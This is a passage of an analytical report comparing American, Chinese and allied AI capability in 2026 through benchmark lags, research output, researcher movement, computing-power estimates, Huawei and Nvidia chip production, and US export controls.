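Brand and Lambert (2026) object in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the last three tests in the table account for most of the gap. CAISI also ran only part of the security test on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest. They also object that CAISI gave every model a simple set of tools and a fixed budget, whereas programmers use models inside more elaborate software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which improves the models' performance.

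The first objection is accurate, but it doesn't show that the gap is unreal. All three models score 90% or more on the science and mathematics tests, so these tests can't separate them by much. Two of the three decisive tests also use questions that DeepSeek was unlikely to have seen. CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. The objection about tools is harder to answer. Better software would probably have raised every model's score, and these results don't show which country's models would have gained more. The two critics disagree on this, since Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

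CAISI is part of NIST, an American government agency, which is another reason for caution about its results. When CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, NIST published a statement by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". A politician's reading of the results does not make the measurements wrong, but it makes checks by other testers more valuable.

In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the company ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level overall with the six-month-old GPT-5.2, and level in cybersecurity with the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 42% on the unpublished software test, against 61% for Opus 4.8. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, also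 found a lag of four months on 70 short security tasks. The lag grew to nearly seven months on longer simulated attacks, which test a weakness that short tasks could miss because a model has to plan and carry out many steps in a row.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. It beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's web-page design contest, and Axios declared in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that America's commanding lead was gone. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. Kimi K3 also did worse than a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

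A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test of the model's hacking skills. The testers asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. In a second test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

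These results show a clear American lead in the most dangerous kinds of attack, but they come from a small number of tests, and the simulated network had no defenders. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get the American models with those safeguards on, while Kimi K3 attempted the attacks despite its safeguards. The American lead may therefore be smaller for a malicious user than the tests suggest.

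Kimi K3.1 Pro, the October successor, was the same underlying model with much more post-training. Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in the world. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming through typed commands, rose from 13% to 67% in three months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives nearly the same score, 65.7%, just below Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot AI had nearly caught up in this one valuable kind of work, but the model's gains elsewhere were much smaller and it remained well behind. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, it improved from 47% to 52%, against 61% for Opus 5.5. On a scientific version of Terminal-Bench, Moonshot AI's own comparison put it 25 points behind Opus 5.5 and 30 behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

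Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 16 October estimate that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model was then Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later and scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's separate cybersecurity index, up from its predecessor's 41%, so the gap may have narrowed since.

| Published | Model | Measure | Lag in months |
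|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese model at each date | ECI (Epoch AI) | 7 on average |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some questions unpublished (CAISI) | 8 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability (CAISI) | 6 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |
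| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis (Raschka) | 3 |

### Why the results differ

The rows for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are the most informative because they show each model's lag on two different measures. For both models, the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which emphasizes coding and agent tasks, is less than half the lag on the broader measure. Chinese laboratories have concentrated on those tasks, which are commercially valuable and can be checked automatically during training.

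Trailing models also look closer to the leaders on public benchmarks than on private ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, used 17 benchmarks to measure how many months open models took to match scores first reached by closed ones. The lag was about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or on similar tasks. People who run private tests also often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and faulty set-ups could have lowered those models' scores and caused some of the difference. CAISI avoided that problem by running the models itself, and it still found a long lag for DeepSeek.

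Performance in real work may also differ from test scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Kimi K3 could score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of agent tests, but still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks. One firm's preference is weak evidence, though it agrees with the results on private tests.

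The most reasonable reading of the 2026 evidence is that Chinese models lag by about four to eight months in general capability. The shorter estimates are valid for coding and office tasks in the weeks after a strong Chinese release. A company that wants a cheap programming assistant could reasonably rely on them, but a government worried about new forms of cyberattack should give more weight to the longer estimates.

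### Whether the gap is closing

Analysts disagree about both the size of the gap and whether it is narrowing. Cloutier and colleagues think open models are catching up faster with each generation. Open models took about 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, which appeared in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which marked the start of the agent era. AISI likewise found that the lag in cybersecurity, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. But the two countries' trend lines move apart in CAISI's May 2026 chart, and the gap has grown since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to the LessWrong analysis.

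Part of this conflict comes from measuring different things. Cloutier and colleagues time how long followers need to match the first model of a new kind, and by then the leaders have usually released better ones. Followers can therefore copy each new idea sooner without getting any closer to the current best model. The starting point also matters. R1 brought the gap to an unusually low level, so almost any comparison starting from that month will show it widening.

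Forecasts have the same problems. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. The task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, which would eventually close the gap if both rates lasted. They may not, because open models improve quickly partly by imitating closed ones, including through distillation.

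Since early 2025, the US lead has not disappeared, but so far it has not compounded either. Chinese laboratories have repeatedly come within a few months of the frontier, which supports the claim that research leads erode quickly. They have not stayed ahead on any broad measure, so overtaking does seem harder than following.

### Where the NATO allies stand

Mistral, a French company, is the only developer based in an allied country on Stanford HAI's chart of leading Arena ratings. Its best model had 1,416 points in March 2026, eight fewer than DeepSeek's. It should win about 38% of comparisons against the top American model and about 43% against the top Chinese model. Mistral looks further behind on Epoch AI's ECI, though those scores are older. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level about eight months earlier, and DeepSeek's R1 had reached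 139 in January 2025.

In October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a much bigger model with a trillion parameters, The Next Web reported. Raschka's comparison gives only an upper limit on its standing. Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models that December, so Large 4 was presumably more than three months behind the American frontier on the same index. Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models, sells mainly to businesses and does not appear on Stanford HAI's chart. It may serve those customers well, but that would not show how close its models are to the frontier.

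Britain's position depends on Google DeepMind. Epoch AI labels the laboratory's models as both American and British, although it also says that every frontier model since 2023 was developed in the United States. DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score, 154, in Epoch's data for December 2025. If Britain shares the credit, a NATO ally was joint first in the world then. By July 2026, however, scaling01 found Google behind the leading Chinese laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index. Without DeepMind, the allies have no model close to the frontier on any of these measures, though in AISI they have one of the most capable groups of testers.

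### Models that the public cannot test

Nearly all these comparisons cover only released models. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April but opened it only to selected organisations, and the public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, in June. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161, against about 156 for Kimi K3 in July.

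A hidden model of this kind affects the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On separate trends for Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the delay would be just under nine months. The backward-looking lag does not change while the follower is still below the hidden model's level. Kimi K3 matched older American models, and the date they appeared does not depend on whether Mythos Preview exists.

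Release delays can also distort the backward-looking lag. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and the delay between Mythos and Fable 5 was about 114 days. Chinese laboratories also delay releases. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work. The real lag between American and Chinese laboratories equals the lag between their public releases plus the American delay minus the Chinese delay. If American developers waited four months and Chinese developers waited one, a public lag of three months would mean a real lag of six.

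Government testers can evaluate some models that the public can't use. When CAISI ran the browser-flaw test, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best publicly available American model 41% and the restricted Mythos Preview 57%. Including Mythos Preview therefore raised the American lead from 20 to 36 percentage points. On another security test, however, the publicly available GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview. CAISI's results still leave out any models that developers choose not to share.

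## Counts of papers, patents, models and researchers

Counts of papers, patents and researchers cover the much larger body of work that models draw on, and they rank the countries differently from tests of finished models. China leads in the volume of this work, while the United States leads in finished models. Europe, which stands in for the NATO allies in most of these statistics, publishes more AI papers than the United States but builds almost none of the well-known models.

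### Papers and citations

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put China's share of the world's AI papers at 23.2% in 2023, and the 2026 edition put it at 17.8% in 2024. Press accounts have cited both figures. The apparent drop is mostly due to a rise in the share of papers with no known country, from 20.7% to 39.3%, which Stanford HAI says was probably caused by changes in the underlying database. Among papers with a known country, China's share was about 29% in both years. The American share of these papers rose slightly, from 11.6% to 12.0%, although its share of all papers fell from 9.2% to 7.3%.

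The count covers English-language papers that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, files under computer science. Stanford HAI runs a program over their titles and abstracts to find the ones about AI. In 2024 the program found about 258,000, or 41% of all computer science papers. The count leaves out an article on reading X-rays with AI if OpenAlex files it under medicine. It also leaves out papers in Chinese, which probably lowers China's count more than any other country's.

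Joint papers also distort the counts. If two researchers in the United States and one in China write a paper together, Stanford HAI gives each country one full credit, whereas fractional counting would give the United States two thirds of a paper and China one third. Full credit favours countries whose researchers often join foreign teams in small numbers. It also makes adding up the allies' totals risky, because a paper by researchers in Germany and Canada would be counted twice.

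China also leads in citations, with 20.6% of the total in 2024, against 19.5% for Europe and 12.6% for the United States. This lead is smaller than its lead in papers because Chinese papers receive fewer citations on average. In 2023 the average American paper received about 45% more citations than the average Chinese one, and the average European paper about 40% more. These figures may still overstate the influence of Chinese research, because researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country and China has the most authors.

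The United States still has the most papers among each year's 100 most cited, but its count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. Hong Kong, counted separately, had 15 in 2024. Some of those papers may also have authors in mainland China, so the combined total is between 41 and 56 and may exceed the US count. The 2024 list could still change as citations accumulate.

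China also does well at selective conferences. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that mainland China and Hong Kong together supplied more than half of the papers at one leading AI conference, and the United States about 32%. China leads in quantity, and the United States now leads in quality only among the most-cited papers, by a narrow margin.

### Patents

China accounted for 69.7% of the world's newly granted AI patents in 2023 and 74.2% in 2024, when it had about 98,000 of the 131,000 granted. The American share in 2024 was 12.1%, down from a peak of 42.8% in 2015, and Europe's was 3%.

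Stanford HAI assigns each invention to the patent office that first granted it, wherever the inventor works. A German carmaker's invention counts as American if the US office grants the first patent, so Europe's 3% share probably understates its inventors' work. The rule might also explain why Luxembourg ranks second in the world in AI patents per person.

Subsidies have inflated Chinese patenting in general. Local governments long paid firms and universities for obtaining patents, whether or not anybody used the inventions. In 2021 the national patent office told them to phase out the payments by 2025. It is unclear how much the payments added to the count of AI patents, but they show that state policy can raise a measure of research without raising capability by the same amount.

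The United States has a large lead in citations from later patents. Stanford HAI credits it with 51.9% of citations to AI patents and China with 29.8%. It also estimates that 44% of Chinese AI patents are still uncited ten years after publication, compared with 19% of American ones. The citation shares cover patents from 2010 to 2024, and for much of that period the United States had a far larger share of patents than it does now. Comparing its 51.9% of citations with its 12.1% of recent patents therefore exaggerates the influence of the average American patent.

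Most patent citations also stay within one country. American applicants must disclose relevant earlier work that they know about, which lengthens their citation lists and probably adds most to the citation counts of other American patents. However, American filings often cite Chinese patents, and do so far more than Chinese filings cite American ones. Even if many Chinese inventions have no influence anywhere, some evidently have influence abroad.

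### Notable models

Stanford HAI counted 50 American models, 30 Chinese models and three from NATO allies for 2025. South Korea had five. The counts come from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. A model qualifies if, for example, it advances the state of the art, has historical significance or attracts many citations.

Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list after each year ends. The 2025 edition counted 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. The 2026 edition reports that output fell in every major region in 2025, so its revised figures for 2024 must be above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China. Comparing the 2025 edition's figures for 2024 with the 2026 edition's figures for 2025 would make it look as if China's output doubled, when it fell.

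Minor and major releases also count equally. OpenAI has 19 entries for 2025 and Anthropic has seven, although Anthropic had the top-rated model in March 2026.

Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 models on the list, and universities alone produced one. But the number of top-100 papers written only by company researchers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Stanford HAI notes that many company laboratories now publish less often or leave out details. Most of the strongest of these laboratories are American, so paper counts increasingly miss the research behind the best American models.

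| Measure | Year | United States | China | NATO allies, or Europe as a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, including those of unknown origin | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | Europe 11.1% |
| Citations of AI papers | 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | Europe 19.5% |
| 100 most-cited papers | 2024 | 46 | 41 | Britain 9, Germany 8, Canada 5 |
| AI patents granted | 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | Europe 3.0% |
| Citations of AI patents | 2010–2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% | Europe 4.2% |
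| Notable models | 2025 | 50 | 30 | 3 |

### Where researchers train and work

The best evidence on leading researchers comes from NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference that accepted about a quarter of submitted papers in 2025. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference and treats the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. By that measure, 29% came from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe. But 59% worked at American institutions, compared with 11% at Chinese and 10% at European ones. America's strength therefore depended on attracting people who had taken their first degrees abroad.

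By the 2022 conference, the share of researchers working in the United States had fallen to 42% and the share working in China had risen to 28%. The Economist repeated the analysis for 2025 in *China is winning the AI talent race* and found that 51% of the researchers had begun their careers in China and about 12% in the United States. For the first time, more papers had lead authors based in China than in either the United States or Europe.

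The share of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China who were working in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Those who had already moved to the United States mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there six years later, while ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three to other countries. The main change is therefore in new arrivals to the United States, whom the study did not cover.

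The United States still relies heavily on AI researchers who came from China in earlier years. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a finding that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

Total numbers of researchers are harder to compare. Stanford HAI ranks the United States first, but it uses data from the firm Zeki, which leaves out China. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Digital Science, a research-data company, includes China and finds more active AI researchers there than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

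### The 89% fall in moves to the United States

The 89% fall since 2017 that Lynch reports is probably in net flow (arrivals minus departures), because the chart beside her statement shows that measure. Net flow can fall because fewer people arrive, more people leave, or both.

Zeki's figures are twelve-month averages, apparently of people per month. The American net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. That still adds about 300 people a year, a tiny number compared with the stock of more than 220,000. Fortune (2026) also notes that more researchers are entering the country than leaving. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* describes a different Zeki report that had already put the balance at zero.

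Lynch adds that the flow fell by 80% in the last year. The Next Web (2026) turned this into a claim that 80% of the whole decline was recent. Applied to the figure of 26, the two percentages imply a net gain of about 236 a month in 2017 and 130 in 2024, so the last year accounts for roughly half of the decline.

Part of the drop could be an artefact, since people often update their online profiles months after they move. BCG estimates that international moves by highly skilled people fell by only 8.5% worldwide in the year to August 2025, so the United States has lost more than the global trend would explain. The $100,000 fee that the American government added to visas for skilled workers in September 2025 came too late to explain most of that year's fall.

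### Movement in Europe and China

Europe seems to have gained AI workers as the United States has become less attractive to them. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) used online career profiles of 1.6 million technical AI workers and found that, for the first time in years, more were moving from the United States to Europe than in the other direction. This group is broader than conference authors and includes many software developers.

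Some national figures in the same data are hard to believe. The number of AI researchers and engineers grew by 65% in Germany and 87% in the Netherlands in 2025 and shrank by 45% in France, according to Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*, which warns that methodology could explain some of the swings. Zeki's figures support that warning, since they show France gaining about one person in 2025 and Germany losing about 29. Job titles and profile coverage can change much faster than people relocate, so the direction of the transatlantic flow is more credible than the national growth rates.

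Neither dataset covers China properly, so evidence about people returning there is indirect. Pal and colleagues found that the Chinese-trained share of the AI workforce fell from 10.6% to 7.7% in the United States in a year, and from 6.2% to 4.5% in France. They attribute this partly to workers returning to China. But a share can also fall because other groups grow, and the Indian-trained share in the United States rose from 15.6% to 19.0% in the same year.

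### The allies as a third research power

Zeki's chart includes ten NATO allies: Germany, Britain, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Denmark. Together they have about 186,000 AI authors and inventors, or 84% of the American total. Including the other 21 allies would narrow the gap. In 2025 the ten had a combined net loss of about 37 people, mostly because of departures from Canada.

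The allies rank third in academic research, and second on some measures. Europe publishes more papers than the United States and receives more citations. The European figures include some countries outside NATO, such as Switzerland, and leave out Canada, but adjusting for this is unlikely to change the order. Europe accounts for 24% of the AI software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that have drawn at least modest interest, compared with 32% for the United States and 11% for China. The Chinese figure is too low because many Chinese developers use domestic sites.

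The allies do worse on the most influential papers and worse still on patents and models. Britain, Germany and Canada together have at most 22 of the 100 most-cited papers, less than half the American number. Based on patents per person, South Korea had about 7,400 patents in 2024 and Japan about 5,300, both more than Europe's 3,900. South Korea also produced more notable models than all the allies together. The allies have many researchers between them, but no common government or company directs their work the way Washington and Beijing can each influence their own laboratories.

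### Research output and the best models

The volume of research is a poor guide to which country builds the best models. China has led in citations of AI papers since the late 2010s, yet American models still lead on broad tests. Ranking countries by the 100 most-cited papers comes closer to the ranking of their models, but partly because papers about successful models are cited often. For example, the 2023 list included the technical reports on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2.

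Skilled researchers seem to help a country stay close behind the leading country. China's share of NeurIPS authors rose before its best models came within months of the American ones. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, returned to China after a doctorate in the United States. By contrast, the DeepSeek team that built the model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025 was educated entirely in China, according to Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*. China's strong supply of graduates therefore gave it a way to catch up that no longer depended on researchers returning from the United States.

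Europe is the best evidence that researchers alone are not enough to produce leading models. In 2019 it employed 10% of the NeurIPS sample and China employed 11%, but in 2025 Europe produced two notable models and China produced 30. China had educated more of the researchers in that sample, so it had more people to keep or win back. Even so, 186,000 AI authors and inventors in ten allied countries should be plenty to staff several frontier laboratories. The allies' shortage of leading models is probably due more to money, computing power and policy than to a lack of researchers.

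## Estimates of who holds the computing power

Countries differ far more in computing power than in their numbers of researchers. The United States is well ahead of China and the NATO allies in every available estimate, but figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about 15%. Nobody publishes a complete count of AI chips, so analysts work from sales, customs records, lists of known sites and satellite images, and these methods measure slightly different things.

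### How analysts count chips

The most detailed estimates start from company accounts. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has sold using the company's quarterly revenue from them, chip prices, and Nvidia's statements about which types it shipped. It then compares the result with Nvidia's disclosure that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips.

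Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, Epoch AI converts its chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory, software or the links between chips, which can matter a lot. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of its hardware research, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

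Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its ownership estimates on company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports of large purchases. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have hardly any compute, though they are among its largest users.

Customs records show where chips went, regardless of who owns them. Their main weakness is that many chips cross borders inside other products. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but makes about 10% and reports importing only 3%. Domestic production and recorded imports therefore account for about half of the chips it uses. Much of the rest presumably arrives in servers, phones and cars. An estimate for AI chips has to include trade in servers, but a customs form may not show which chips a server contains.

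Satellite images can help estimate the computing power of a single site. For Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, analysts studied seven high-resolution images taken over several years. They judged that a building was operating if its structure was complete and the cooling-tower fans left coloured blurs in the image, a sign that they were turning. They estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and converted that power into compute using the efficiency of the chips Huawei had available. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment and about 81,000 H100e. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

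Such estimates depend on assumptions about what is inside the buildings. Another building at Horinger can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, but it adds only about 37,000 H100 equivalents to Epoch AI's forecast for 2028. This is because Epoch AI assumes that chips will fill 76% of the racks, the rate reported for the area, and that each chip will have half the on-paper performance of an H100.

### Why China's share ranges from 5% to 15%

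| China's share | What the estimate measures | Period | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Computing power of chips that Chinese companies own | End of 2025 | Left out |
| About 10% | Computing power that ended up in China | Since 2022 | Included only if trade records captured them |
| About 11% | Electrical power of chips that Chinese companies own | 2026 | Left out |
| About 15% | Computing power of known clusters in China | March 2025 | Included only if they were in a known cluster |

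Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure for China's share, just over 5%. It leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate is about 10% for China since 2022, against 72% for the United States. That estimate is based on customs records and also counts the chips China makes itself.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures the hardware by its electrical power. China's share is 11.5% on this measure, compared with about 5% of computing power, because its chips are less efficient. The two shares imply that a watt of Chinese-owned hardware delivers about 40% as much computing as a watt elsewhere. Electrical power is a useful measure for planning grids, but it greatly overstates how much AI China can train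 or run.

The 15% figure comes from a list of clusters, groups of chips that work together, which covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of world capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using similar data, treated the Chinese total as a lower bound because many systems in China are hard to verify. China's share could still be too high if the list missed a larger proportion of American capacity. Europe 2031 also gives 15%, but as a forecast of China's share in 2031.

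Smuggling explains much of the difference between estimates that put China's share of the world's AI compute at 5% and those that put it at 10%. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million of these. Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 raises its share to about 8.5%, and the full range of smuggling estimates gives a share of 7% to 13%. The most reasonable estimate for AI compute inside China is therefore 8% to 10% of the world total, not counting the foreign servers that China rents.

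### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

China's future share of computing power depends largely on the chips it can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, about four times as many. The average Nvidia chip also has, on paper, about 6.6 times as much computing power as the average Huawei chip.

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
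|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100e | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei's output is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. China and the United States both have other chip designers. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei is expected to produce in the whole year.

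Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result. It estimated Huawei's 2026 output at under 3% of Nvidia's on its central assumptions, and about 4% if Huawei made twice as many chips. The agreement is reassuring, but the two studies are only partly independent because both rely on the companies' published specifications and plans.

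Much of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign parts. About 430,000 of the chips are older Ascend 910Cs, which use Korean memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. McGuire adds that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign parts to run out in 2026.

### Memory, transistors and chip size

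Huawei is most urgently short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the computing die and feed it data quickly. Without enough HBM, a fast chip is idle much of the time. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in volume. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic suppliers provide in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Multiplied together, the two 2028 gaps would leave Huawei producing about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia if it used only Chinese HBM.

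Huawei has designed its chips to cope with the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of its expected production in 2026, uses a slower but more plentiful kind of memory. Huawei built it for the stage at which a model processes the user's request, which needs a lot of calculation but relatively little movement of data. It saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the answer.

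A chip can do more work if it fits more transistors, the tiny switches that carry out calculations, into the same area. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about 113 million into a square millimetre with its best process in mass production. TSMC fits about 224 million with the process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the machines it would need to close this gap, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own versions of these machines before 2030.

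Huawei could use larger dies instead, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the share of good dies is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area in square centimetres. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, compared with 45% of dies the size of the 950's (about 400 square millimetres). The lower yield of large dies probably explains why Huawei's newest chip has weaker specifications than its predecessor, many of whose dies reportedly came from TSMC.

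Huawei plans to quadruple performance from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process should raise density by only 20%, so Huawei would need a further 3.3-fold gain, mainly from putting more silicon in each package. Any failure in joining the pieces would then waste a more expensive product. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages and should begin stacking layers of computing dies in 2028, two years before Huawei plans to.

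### What linked systems and software can offset

Chips that train a frontier model together lose time waiting for data from one another. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips with very fast links, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. A customer who needs one powerful system can therefore get it from Huawei even though its chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but the system uses more electricity and space.

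Linking chips helps a customer use more of the chips' capacity, but it doesn't increase the supply. Under McGuire's high assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of its larger SuperPods by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks. Software has a similar limit. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, and better software could raise that. But Epoch AI's figure of under 4% is already based on the full on-paper speed of both companies' chips.

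Huawei's chips look more competitive when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the two chips provide equal memory speed per dollar. Memory speed matters more when a model is generating long answers, so a Chinese company that wants to run existing models could find Huawei's chips good value, if it can get enough of them.

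### Export controls from 2022 to December 2026

The United States imposed controls on chipmaking equipment and on particular companies, including Huawei, before it began to restrict AI chips in general. The table lists the main decisions since the general restrictions began.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 |
| October 2023 | Widens the ban to more chips |
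| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but announces in May that it will not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then relents in July |
| December 2025 | Approves sales of the more powerful H200 |
| May 2026 | Confirms that exporters need licences to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
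| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries |

The H200 decision was the largest relaxation. By McGuire's comparison, the chip has more than six times the processing power of the H20. In return for approval, Nvidia agreed to give the American government 25% of its H200 sales to China, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, stopped presuming that it would refuse applications and began to judge each one separately, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States and certify that American customers had enough supply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds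 that buyers had to screen their own customers, including remote users.

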